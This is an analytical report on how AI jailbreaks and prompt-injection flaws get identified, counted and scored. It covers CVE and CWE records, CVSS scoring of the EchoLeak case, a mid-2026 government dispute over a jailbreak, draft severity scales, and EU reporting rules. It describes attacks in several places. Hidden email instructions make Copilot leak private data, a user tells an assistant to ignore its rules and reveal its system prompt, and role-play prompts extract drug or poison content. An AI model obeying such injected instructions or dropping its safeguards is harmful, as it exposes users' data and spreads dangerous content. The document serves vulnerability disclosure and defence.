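| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
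| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

If a jailbreak works on 5% of attempts and two reviewers each try it ten times, there is about a 48% chance that it will work for only one of them. They might then disagree about whether the flaw exists, even though their results differ only by chance.

Success rates are also a poor way to match reports. If the person reporting the jailbreak succeeds in 10 of 200 attempts, her measured rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 9.0%. A reviewer who succeeds in one of ten attempts measures 10%, with an interval of about 2% to 40%. These results are equally consistent with one flaw or two different flaws.

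### What a record would need

Like a record of a repair, a record of a jailbreak would need the date of the test and the versions of the model and its safeguards. For someone else to repeat the test, it would also need:

- **The sampling settings.** The most important is usually temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. A jailbreak may work at a high temperature and almost never at a low one.
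- **The number of trials.** The record should include failures, and show how many attempts used each wording.
- **The success rate and its interval.** A rate of 5% from 20 attempts is much weaker evidence than the same rate from 2,000.
- **How the tester judged success.** If 30 of 200 answers are not refusals but a chemist finds only 10 of them useful, the success rate could be 15% or 5%.

FLARE-AI's form has room for success counts but doesn't require them. A CVE record has fields for versions and dates, and a CNA could put the other details in the record's written description. Customers of a hosted service would often need the company's help to fill in the version and settings.

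Sometimes the settings themselves are the flaw. CWE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* includes CWE-1434, which covers products whose settings make the model produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs. Such a flaw is easier to identify than most jailbreaks because an engineer can point to the setting and change it.

### How often jailbreaks transfer

A jailbreak transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was developed for. Tests of recent chatbots give mixed results. The two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's 2025 note worked on all or nearly all of the services listed there, but FAR.AI found broadly effective jailbreaks for only two of the four models it tested.

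Neither result gives a general transfer rate. CERT/CC's two jailbreaks are probably not typical, since they were notable for how widely they worked. FAR.AI looked for a successful attack on each model, which shows whether a method transfers but not whether a particular prompt does.

Any measured transfer rate also depends on how many times the tester tries. Suppose a prompt works 30% of the time on one model, 6% on another, 2% on a third and 0.5% on a fourth. It works on all four, but a tester who tries it ten times on each has these chances of noticing:

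| Model | True success rate | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 97% |
| B | 6% | 46% |
| C | 2% | 18% |
| D | 0.5% | 5% |

On average she would see it work on fewer than two of the four models. If she reported only those, the makers of the others might never receive a warning.

A high transfer rate is a good reason to tell many companies about a jailbreak, but it does not determine how many CVE IDs to assign. Under the CVE program's rules, that number depends more on the repairs than on whether the models share a weakness, and each company may need its own repair.

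### Types of weakness and CWE-1427

A CVE ID identifies one instance of a weakness, while a CWE code identifies a type of weakness. Unsafe deserialisation, for example, is a type (CWE-502), and the React flaw is an instance of it with its own CVE ID. A type needs no version number and can remain valid for decades, so it avoids several of the problems with counting jailbreaks.

CWE-1427 is the weakness type closest to prompt injection. According to CWE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, it applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in such a way that the model can't distinguish a user's text from the developer's instructions. It is a more specific form of CWE-77, command injection, so Microsoft was imprecise but not wrong when it assigned CWE-77 to a prompt injection flaw in Copilot.

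Under CWE's guidance, a jailbreak may have a root cause other than CWE-1427, and so may a flaw in which a product trusts third-party material it shouldn't. Analysts don't always follow this guidance. Two recent records under CWE-1427, for the financial agents Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha, describe instructions that an attacker hides in web pages or documents.

Some jailbreaks may fit better under CWE-1426, which covers products that do not adequately check a model's output against their security, content or privacy policy. But CWE acknowledged in April 2026 that attacks on AI are still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses they exploit. The word "jailbreak", for example, describes what a user achieves without identifying what is wrong with the model.

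CWE could include a weakness type for learned behaviour, because it describes most weaknesses by what a product does insecurely, whether the cause is code, configuration or training data. Version 5.0, which CWE's *News & Events* (2026) announced on 28 October, lets editors record the stage of AI development at which a weakness arises. Editors can also now mark two types as overlapping, which could help with the unclear boundary between prompt injection and jailbreaks.

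### The records that cite CWE-1427

The number of CVE records citing CWE-1427 rose from 19 in mid-October 2026 to 29 in mid-November. This is tiny beside the more than 100,000 CVE records that VulnCheck counted for 2026 alone. Nine of the most recent show what these records have in common:

| Product | Flaw | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Strands Agents Tools | A prompt can turn off the feature that hides passwords and keys | 0.8.6 |
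| DeepSeek-Reasonix | Outside text enters the prompt through an unsafe function | 2.53.0 |
| GitLab | A user can insert text into an AI agent's instructions | 19.2.8, 19.3.5 and 19.4.2 |
| Johnson Controls EasyIO installer | An attacker can exploit the order in which it searches for files | None listed |
| LangAlpha | The agent runs commands without human approval | None listed |
| Lavish | A local server accepts requests without checking who sent them | 0.1.43 |
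| OpsTree REMS | A user can make the assistant reveal its system prompt | None listed |
| Vibe-Trading | The agent runs commands without human approval | 0.1.7 |
| Vikunja | Project titles and task text enter an agent's instructions | 2.7.1 |

All nine records name a software product and its affected versions, and six give a fixed version. None names a model as the affected product. DeepSeek-Reasonix includes a model maker's name, but its record concerns a function in one of the program's files. The Johnson Controls record is probably in the wrong category, because the attack it describes does not involve a language model.

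None of the nine gives a success rate either, and most don't need one. For example, LangAlpha always lacks the approval step, even though its model may follow a hidden instruction only some of the time. Another analyst can read the code to confirm that the step is missing, and its developers can add it in a new version.

The counting rules work well for products such as Amazon's Strands Agents Tools. CWE lists an earlier flaw in one of the package's tools, which could run code without the user's consent. Amazon fixed that flaw in version 0.8.5 and the password flaw in version 0.8.6. Both have the same CWE code, but they have separate CVE IDs because Amazon could fix one without the other.

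The REMS flaw is the closest of the nine to a jailbreak, because a user tells the assistant to ignore its rules. VulnCheck gave it a CVE ID, but CERT/CC gave only internal numbers to two similar flaws in The Librarian. Who handles the report can evidently affect whether this kind of flaw gets a CVE ID.

### How many CVE records concern AI

The 29 records cover only a small part of the AI flaws in the CVE list. Maugeri's study sorted about 128,000 records into three groups using an actor-critic design, in which one AI agent proposes an answer and another criticises it.

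| Group | Share | Approximate number of records |
|---|---|---|
| Not related to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| AI supply chain: traditional flaws in the software that AI products depend on | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI: flaws open to attacks on the AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |

The agents then matched the adversarial group to a NIST list of attacks on AI. Some categories had few records, although disclosures of adversarial flaws had increased since 2024.

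The study's abstract gives no error rate for the sorting, and even a low one could matter because AI flaws are rare among the records. If the agents wrongly labelled 0.5% of the unrelated records as adversarial, they would add about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the whole adversarial group. The finding that most records are unrelated to AI would still hold, but the split between the two AI groups is less certain.

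Maugeri essentially finds that the CVE program is not yet ready for AI flaws. He concludes that current disclosure practices capture attacks on AI poorly, and recommends making records more detailed and using sources beyond the CVE list, such as full advisories.

A later count suggests that the total is growing quickly. TrendAI's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, from Trend Micro, a company that sells security products, examined 330,239 CVE records and found 6,086 published between 2018 and 2025 that directly affected AI systems. Of these, 2,130 were from 2025, 34.6% more than in 2024, while CVE records overall rose by 17.9%. Trend Micro sorted the records differently from Maugeri, so its count is not a direct update of Maugeri's. It also doesn't show how many of the flaws lay in a model's behaviour.

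### Which flaws can keep an identifier

A stable identifier needs something that stays the same between one person's test and the next. Some AI flaws have this and others don't:

| Kind of flaw | What stays the same | Can it keep an identifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug in AI software | The code in a given version | Yes |
| Prompt injection through a product that lacks a control | The missing control in a given version | Yes |
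| Backdoor or accidental defect in one downloadable model | The model file | Yes, if the record includes test results |
| Jailbreak of a hosted model | The prompt and the date of the test | Only as a record of that test |
| Technique that works on many models | The general method | Yes, as a type |
| One wording of a jailbreak | The exact text | Not usefully, because rewording is so easy |

Downloadable models suit identifiers better than NVIDIA's position suggests. Two researchers can use a hash to confirm that they have the same file, run it with the same settings and compare their success rates.

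Jailbreaks of hosted models are the hardest flaws to identify and count. A record could show that a technique worked in 10 of 200 attempts on a named service on 3 November 2026, and this would remain true whatever the company changed afterwards. But a researcher who found a similar jailbreak in December could not be sure it was the same flaw. She could only add her own result and note which technique it seemed to use.

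The AI Vulnerability Database could already accommodate this because it keeps vulnerabilities separate from reports of concrete incidents. The textbook jailbreak could have one entry for the technique and up to 12 dated reports, one for each pairing of wording and model. So far, few people have used the database this way. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023, and only ten reports. The database also concentrates on flaws that arise while developers are building a system, so it would have to expand to cover chatbots already in use.

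## Whether a severity score can describe a model flaw

Security teams use severity scores to decide which flaws to deal with first. The usual scoring system is CVSS, maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* divides the ratings behind a score into four groups. Base ratings describe the flaw itself and stay the same over time and for every user. Threat ratings cover things that change, such as whether attackers have a working exploit, and environmental ratings cover one organisation's own systems. Supplemental ratings add information without changing the score. Public records usually give only the base score.

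### Calculating EchoLeak's score

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could email hidden instructions to an office worker. When she later asked Copilot a question, it might read the email along with her other files and send private information to the attacker. She did not have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and scored it 9.3 under CVSS version 3.1.

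The score depends on eight ratings, most of which stand for a fixed number:

| Question | Rating for EchoLeak | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attack come from? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| How complex is it? | Low complexity | 0.77 |
| What access does the attacker need first? | None | 0.85 |
| Does a victim have to do something? | No | 0.85 |
| Can the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component? | Yes | Changes the formula |
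| How much confidentiality is lost? | High | 0.56 |
| How much integrity is lost? | Low | 0.22 |
| How much availability is lost? | None | 0 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Combine the three losses: 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568.
2. Convert the result into an impact score. When damage can spread, the formula is 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵, which gives about 4.72.
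3. Multiply the first four numbers together and then by 8.22. This gives an exploitability score of about 3.89.
4. Add the two scores, multiply by 1.08 because damage can spread, and round up to one decimal place. The result is 9.3.

Small disagreements about the ratings can change the score a lot. An analyst would get 7.5 if she thought the damage stayed within Copilot and affected only confidentiality, or if she considered the attack complex but kept Microsoft's other ratings.

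The complexity rating is the only part of the formula that could reflect how often an attack works. The rating has only two values, so an analyst has to treat an attack that succeeds once in 100 attempts either like one that always succeeds or like one that needs rare conditions. Version 4.0 replaced the formula with a lookup table based on experts' rankings, but still has no field for a success rate.

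### A jailbreak that scores zero

If a jailbroken chatbot explains how to make a deadly poison, the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are all rated "none". The impact is therefore zero, and CVSS sets the whole base score to 0, however easy the attack is. The chatbot would get the same score for repeating a rude joke. Version 4.0 has the same rule.

A jailbreak could be scored as a small loss of integrity, because a safeguard has failed. If it had no other impact and were rated as easy to exploit as possible, it would score 5.3. The score would be the same whether the model produced text about a poison or a rude joke, because CVSS has no rating for what a text allows its reader to do.

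The classifier flaw that CERT/CC described scored 10.0, the maximum, because the score measures harm through malfunctioning systems, which includes a car that misreads a road sign but not a person who follows a poison recipe. CVSS version 4.0 lets an organisation record that a flaw could injure people, but only if the injury would result from a loss of integrity or availability in some system.

In published attempts to apply CVSS to AI, analysts have had to stretch its categories. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, scored ten attacks and failures involving AI agents under version 4.0. In one, a criminal uses an AI system to impersonate someone and extort money from a chief executive. OWASP rated the confidentiality and integrity losses as high, which gave a score of 7.4, while noting that the attack targets the person and the data. Another, in which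 an attacker gradually steers an assistant into giving inaccurate answers, scored only 2.1. All ten involve some loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, so none shows how CVSS would score a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text.

Research on jailbreaks has often left out severity. Jiang, Li and colleagues point out that mainstream jailbreak evaluations give only a yes or no result and don't measure how harmful the output is. That is enough to calculate a success rate, but it doesn't help an official decide how urgently to respond.

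### The dispute over Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how severe a jailbreak was, and they had no common scale for comparing their views. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive security work.

Amazon's researchers jailbroke Fable 5 within days and reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with US officials. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) names the Treasury Secretary among the officials involved.

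On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department's export controls barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The controls also affected Anthropic's own work, because many of its staff were born abroad and needed the models to do their jobs.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other company officials spoke to the administration after learning that the controls were coming. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), they argued that the jailbreak was relatively simple, that other models could do the same, and that it did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. In the public statements that CNAS quotes, the company called it a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" supported by "verbal evidence", while the administration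 emphasised that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic chose to give her the report, but she is an outside specialist and saw the evidence directly.

Anthropic later published tests to support its position. Three less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could also reproduce Fable 5's demonstration of how to exploit one of those vulnerabilities. The eight included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

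These results are good evidence that this jailbreak gave attackers little help. But the government seems to have been worried about later jailbreaks. According to Paubox, a company that sells secure email, officials feared that users would unlock the dangerous abilities Anthropic had warned about, and Amazon's report convinced them that such jailbreaks were imminent. One minor jailbreak can be a sign that worse ones exist, and testing it on weaker models can't rule that out.

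The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. CyberScoop describes the outcome as an agreement with the Commerce Department after weeks of negotiation.

### Anthropic's draft scale

When the controls ended, Anthropic said it was working on a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and it published an early draft within days. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

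A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond existing tools | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
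| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise the reviewer adds the four scores, and the total determines the initial level. The reviewer can then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three reasons for raising it: the output is dangerous enough on its own to need a response, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other open findings.

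The quality of the output also affects the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 50 possible vulnerabilities and only two are real, an attacker still needs the expertise to recognise those two, so the score should be lower.

Anthropic published example ratings with the draft. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that a public prompt disabling a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks would be rated CJS-4. Getting a model to produce an SQL injection example like those in common tutorials would be rated CJS-0.

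Three of the examples are hypothetical cases involving Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used Java logging library. In two of them, someone jailbreaks a model into finding the flaw in December 2021, the month it became public, when no other tool could find it, so the capability gain is large. In the third, someone does this today, when every scanner detects the flaw. The capability gain and the level are then both zero, even though the model has done the same thing.

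Anthropic intends to use the scale to decide how fast to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as those attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It also planned to have a team watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

### Three other methods

CNAS published its own proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. CNAS wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency to reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and judge their severity on four axes:

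- universality, or how many prompts and subjects the jailbreak works on
- depth, or whether it works for one question, a longer conversation or a long task by an AI agent
- unlocks, or how dangerous the resulting content is
- diffusion, or how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak

Three of these resemble Anthropic's axes, but depth is different. Depth matters because safeguards can fail at different points. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute needed only hours to jailbreak Fable 5 for a single exchange and days to extend the attack to longer agent tasks. CNAS does not combine the axes into a single number. It wants the government to match its response to the assessment, with options ranging from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities or cutting off public access.

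OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now at version 0.8, keeps CVSS as its starting point. It is mainly for AI agents, and raises the CVSS score according to how much freedom the agent has. An assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, including whether it can act without human approval, which tools it controls and whether it remembers earlier sessions. The formula is:

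AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier] × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown that it works, and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak protections to 0.67 for strong ones.

The assistant that someone steers into giving inaccurate answers has a CVSS score of 2.1, and its factors add up to 6.5. The increase is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, which brings the final score to 7.1. OWASP takes a large increase like this as a sign that the owner should restrict the agent's tools, memory or independence instead of concentrating on a patch. Britain's NCSC gives similar advice about prompt injection.

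The increase also makes very different flaws look alike. Sorting OWASP's ten worked examples into its severity bands gives:

| Severity | Number by CVSS | Number by AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Critical (9.0–10.0) | 3 | 7 |
| High (7.0–8.9) | 3 | 3 |
| Medium (4.0–6.9) | 3 | 0 |
| Low (0.1–3.9) | 1 | 0 |

A team with these ten flaws would learn little from AIVSS about which to fix first. OWASP's examples all assume weak protections, so real scores would vary more. But when protections are strong, the mitigation factor caps scores at 6.7, so even a flaw with a CVSS score of 10 is rated medium. OWASP calls the factor's current value provisional and expects to adjust it as organisations report how well their protections work.

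0din, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, uses a formula that doesn't depend on CVSS. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives a score from 0 to 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × share of companies affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects affected + 0.3 × output quality)

0din measures the last two with five standard tests. Four concern dangerous substances, and the fifth checks how much of a Harry Potter chapter a model reproduces word for word. The formula weights all subjects equally, so the subject adds as much to the score of a jailbreak that works only on the Harry Potter test as to one that works only on the nerve agent test. The formula measures how widely a jailbreak works and how detailed the answers are, but has no separate term for how much harm they could do.

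### One jailbreak on every scale

In a hypothetical case, a short role-play prompt on a public forum works on 12 of 20 chatbots, from four of five companies. The chatbots recite a copyrighted novel, describe how to make an illegal drug, and find software flaws that free scanners also find. The prompt works in a single message, and nobody's data leaks.

If the flaw passes two of the five tests and the average output quality is 80%, its score on 0din's scale is 10 × (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 6.5.

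The AIVSS score depends on the product. A plain chatbot without tools might get half a point each for its use of ordinary language, variable answers, hidden reasoning and memory within a conversation. These add up to 2 out of 10, so with a CVSS score of 0 the result is 10 × 0.2 × 0.97, or 1.9. The same prompt in a powerful agent whose factors add up to 7.5 would score 7.3.

| Method | Rating | Main reason |
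|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 0 | No loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability |
| CJS | CJS-0 | Free tools already find the same software flaws |
| CNAS | No total: high universality and diffusion, low depth and unlocks | Works across subjects and is public, but gives people little they couldn't already get |
| AIVSS, plain chatbot | 1.9 | The product can do little by itself |
| AIVSS, powerful agent | 7.3 | The product has broad access and independence |
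| 0din | 6.5 | Works on most companies' models, with detailed answers |

The CVSS and CJS scores are both zero, but for different reasons. Any jailbreak that only produces text would score zero under CVSS, while the CJS score would rise if the chatbots could find flaws that no other tool can. CJS also doesn't count the drug instructions because it covers only hacking.

A second jailbreak can reverse the order. Suppose one researcher has secretly used a jailbreak to get one company's model to find a critical, unknown flaw in software that millions of people use. The jailbreak works on nothing else. If 0din added hacking to its subjects, this jailbreak would score about 3.6 even with perfect output, well below the forum prompt. On the CJS scale, it would get the full score for capability gain, and Anthropic lists a find like this among the reasons to raise a level. The jailbreak itself would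 still score 0 on CVSS, although the software flaw could get a CVE ID and a high score.

The methods also treat unreliable attacks differently. A jailbreak that needs many retries scores lower on Anthropic's ease of weaponisation axis, but AIVSS adds up to a full point for an agent whose behaviour varies, because its owner can't predict what it will do. Each choice makes sense for its purpose, but a company that published only the final scores would hide the disagreement. Publishing the rating on each axis would be more useful to officials and customers, who could still weigh the axes differently.

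### A decision instead of a score

CISA had already moved away from severity scores for ordinary software. On 10 June, the day after Fable 5's release, it issued a directive that requires US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them postpone lower-risk ones. CISA (2026) says the directive combines BOD 22-01, on exploited vulnerabilities, with BOD 19-02, which had based deadlines for fixing flaws in internet-facing systems on their CVSS severity.

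CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the deadline for fixing a flaw on whether the vulnerable system is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is on the list of exploited vulnerabilities, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether the attacker gains partial or total control of the system. For the least serious flaws, an agency can sometimes wait until a system's next major upgrade, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. For the most serious ones, the agency must also check whether attackers got in before the fix.

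The questions come from SSVC, a decision tree that CISA developed with the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. An analyst answers a series of questions, and the answers lead to an action rather than a total score. NetSec.News lists five questions in CISA's general version, which cover exploitation, technical impact, automation, the affected system's importance to an organisation's mission, and the effect on public well-being. The least urgent result is "Track", which means patching on the normal schedule, and the most urgent is "Act".

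There are good reasons not to prioritize software flaws by severity score alone. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites research which found that choosing flaws by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. In September, Geller (2026) reported in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* that CISA had also stopped publishing its weekly lists of new vulnerabilities as part of a shift to prioritization.

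However, the directive itself would not help with a jailbreak. CISA publishes the answers to three of the four questions for each CVE ID, so it publishes none for a jailbreak that has no CVE ID. The question about impact also asks how much control an attacker gains over a system, so, like CVSS, it does not cover a poison recipe.

The general version of SSVC is more promising because analysts using it assess effects on public well-being, so they could count the poison recipe even if the attacker controls nothing. The method also allows organisations to reach different decisions about the same flaw. If a jailbreak made a model ignore its rules, a shop whose chatbot only gives opening hours could wait for the model's maker to act, while a hospital whose assistant can read patients' records might need to disconnect it the same day.

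A decision tree also avoids some false precision. The analyst doesn't need to assign a severity score to an attack that works in 1% of attempts, only to judge whether an attacker can automate it. The attack can be automated if a script can make 300 attempts without being blocked. If monitoring stops the script after 20 attempts, the analyst's answer may change, and so may the decision.

Someone still has to collect the evidence for each answer. For a hosted model, the customer often can't measure how frequently an attack works, and the maker can't see everything the customer has connected to the model, so they would have to divide the questions between them. Yes-or-no answers can also hide progress. If a company reduced an attack's success rate from 50% to 2%, an analyst might still answer that attackers can automate it, and the recommended action would stay the same.

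OWASP is drafting an SSVC method for AI agents with industry and academic partners, to be used alongside AIVSS. This division of work seems sensible because a developer could publish facts about the jailbreak, and each customer could use a decision tree to decide what to do about its own system.

### Objections to the draft scale

The most obvious objection is that AI companies would be grading their own models. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by those companies will lack credibility, and that OWASP or another industry body should take it over. The writer is a founding member of the AIVSS project, which has a competing scale, but the concern is reasonable. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic's own tests suggested little or no capability gain. A reviewer who accepted those results might have rated the jailbreak CJS-0 while the government was treating it as a threat to national security.

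Companies already grade flaws in their own software, often without a second score from NIST. The rule against lowering a level also gives a company less room to explain away a bad result. The company can still score the axes too low, which is why proposals for an independent grader, including CNAS's, go further.

The scale could still have made the June dispute easier to resolve. Anthropic and the government mostly failed to address each other's arguments about whether the jailbreak was serious. With a draft like this, officials could have asked for evidence on capability gain, and government testers could have tried the same tasks on the other models. The two sides might still have disagreed about future jailbreaks, and no score for the current one could resolve that.

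Another objection is that the draft does not account for what a deployed system can access. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer service chatbot with a model that controls a company's live computer systems. The same jailbreak could be embarrassing in the first and disastrous in the second, but it would get the same CJS level in both.

CVSS base scores have the same limitation by design. CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes them as "system-agnostic, worst-case severity" and strongly recommends that organisations add threat and environmental ratings. AI customers could make similar adjustments with AIVSS or a decision tree. But Resilient Cyber expects that most organisations won't, since most never did for CVSS. If so, many would apply Anthropic's level directly to systems it was not meant to describe.

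The moving baseline is harder to judge. On the CJS scale, a jailbreak's severity can fall without anyone repairing the model, because other tools have caught up. If several companies release models that can find the same difficult vulnerabilities, the capability gain from jailbreaking any one of them drops to zero. Each company could then truthfully report less severe jailbreaks while more criminals had access to that ability. If ENISA is right about how quickly downloadable models catch up, ratings from the summer of 2026 may already need review.

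Anthropic can reply that the scale measures how much danger a particular jailbreak adds. Blocking a model from finding Log4Shell today would protect nobody and would hinder people who repair software. This is a good reason to use a moving baseline when a company decides which jailbreak to work on next. But a moving baseline also means that a government can't use the scale to judge how dangerous AI-assisted hacking has become overall.

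Recording the date and the tools used for comparison would remove much of the confusion. A jailbreak record could follow CVSS, which keeps its base ratings fixed and puts changing information in a separate group. The fixed part would describe what the model produced, and the dated part would list which other tools could produce the same output at the time.

Discoverability also complicates the score. A jailbreak scores lower while a trusted reporter keeps it secret and higher once it becomes public, which reflects the danger at each moment. But if a company based its rewards on the severity level, a careful researcher could earn less than someone whose technique had already leaked. A company could avoid this by basing rewards on the other three axes.

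In late November 2026, Anthropic still described the framework as an early draft, and it appears not to have published a later version. AIVSS is also unfinished, at version 0.8. The companies that Anthropic named as partners in June have had about five months to agree on a common scale, but as of December an official who received a new jailbreak report would still have to choose between several incompatible methods.

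## Whether national teams have the legal duty and the staff to handle model flaws

A national team can grade a jailbreak only if someone reports it and the team has the authority and time to investigate. The EU now requires companies to report some exploited flaws to national teams. The United States and India have rules that mention AI, but these mainly concern government agencies and attacks that have already happened. National teams in all three places also face a fast-growing number of ordinary bugs.

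### What companies must report in the EU

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security rules for software and connected devices on the EU market. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but the duty to report began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send a national CSIRT and ENISA an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, both through a shared platform. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available. *AI in every product the 24 hour reporting duty included*, a guide by the law firm CMS, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

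The CRA's reporting duty suits AI flaws better in some ways than CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares the two systems' central terms, "actively exploited" in the EU and "known exploited" in the US. CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE ID and defenders can take a clear action. The CRA requires neither, and a company can report a measure that only reduces the risk, such as a new safeguard classifier.

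The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw of a product with digital elements" that a cyber threat can exploit. A product with digital elements is software or hardware, and any remote processing by its maker that it needs to function. An older EU law defines a cyber threat broadly, as anything that could harm computer systems, their users or other people.

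Prompt injection fits this definition easily. If a hidden instruction makes an email assistant forward private messages, the product has a weakness and an attacker has used it against the user.

A jailbreak that produces a poison recipe is harder to classify. It might count as a "susceptibility" because the word is broad, and the recipe could harm other people. But *Actively exploited vulnerability*, an explanation of the reporting rule, describes a malicious actor who uses a flaw to breach the security of users or others. Someone who obtains a recipe hasn't breached anyone's security in the usual sense.

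Whether the CRA applies also depends on how people reach a model. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance*, the CRA covers an app that people install on a phone, but not a web application that they use only through a browser, unless it supports a covered product. A chatbot's phone app would therefore be covered, along with the maker's servers that answer users' questions. The same chatbot in a browser could be outside the CRA, even if both use the same model and the same jailbreak works on both.

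It is unclear whether the CRA covers a downloadable model's weights on their own. The act defines software as computer code. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) explains that this generally means either source code or the machine code that a processor runs, and a file of weights is neither. A company that builds the weights into an app still sells a covered product.

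Finally, the duty applies only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the flaw "without permission of the system owner". The owner of a hosted chatbot is the company that runs it, and its terms normally forbid jailbreaks. But a criminal who runs a downloaded model on his own computer is the system owner, so he needs no one else's permission.

The table applies these conditions to five cases:

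| Case | Does the CRA cover the product? | Must the maker report it? |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction makes an installed email assistant leak messages to a criminal | Yes | Yes |
| The same attack works on an assistant that people use only in a browser | Probably not | Probably not |
| A criminal jailbreaks a chatbot's phone app to get a poison recipe | Yes | Unclear |
| A researcher jailbreaks the same app in a test | Yes | No, because she is not malicious |
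| A criminal jailbreaks a model that he runs on his own computer | Unclear | Probably not |

Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the unclear cases, and it would have a practical reason to read the definition narrowly. From December 2027, companies may not sell covered products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. If every jailbreak counted as a vulnerability, almost any product with a chatbot would break that rule as soon as it went on sale. CERT/CC's staff had a similar worry in 2020, when they noted that every machine-learning model might need a CVE ID on release.

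Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ* says the Commission does not expect a patch for every vulnerability. The law firm Orrick's guide *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that companies cannot eliminate all risk but must reduce what remains enough to meet the CRA's requirements. A company could accept that its chatbot has a flaw and limit what an attacker can do with it, much as Britain's NCSC recommends. If it cannot reduce the risk enough, it may have to change the product's design or purpose.

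### What the national team can do with a report

Under the CRA, anyone, including researchers, may report a vulnerability in a covered product to a national CSIRT or ENISA, whether or not attackers are using it. The CSIRT has to process the report but may deal with companies' compulsory notifications first. ENISA's Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho told Help Net Security that another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, similarly obliges the CSIRT to receive vulnerability reports but does not oblige organisations to send them.

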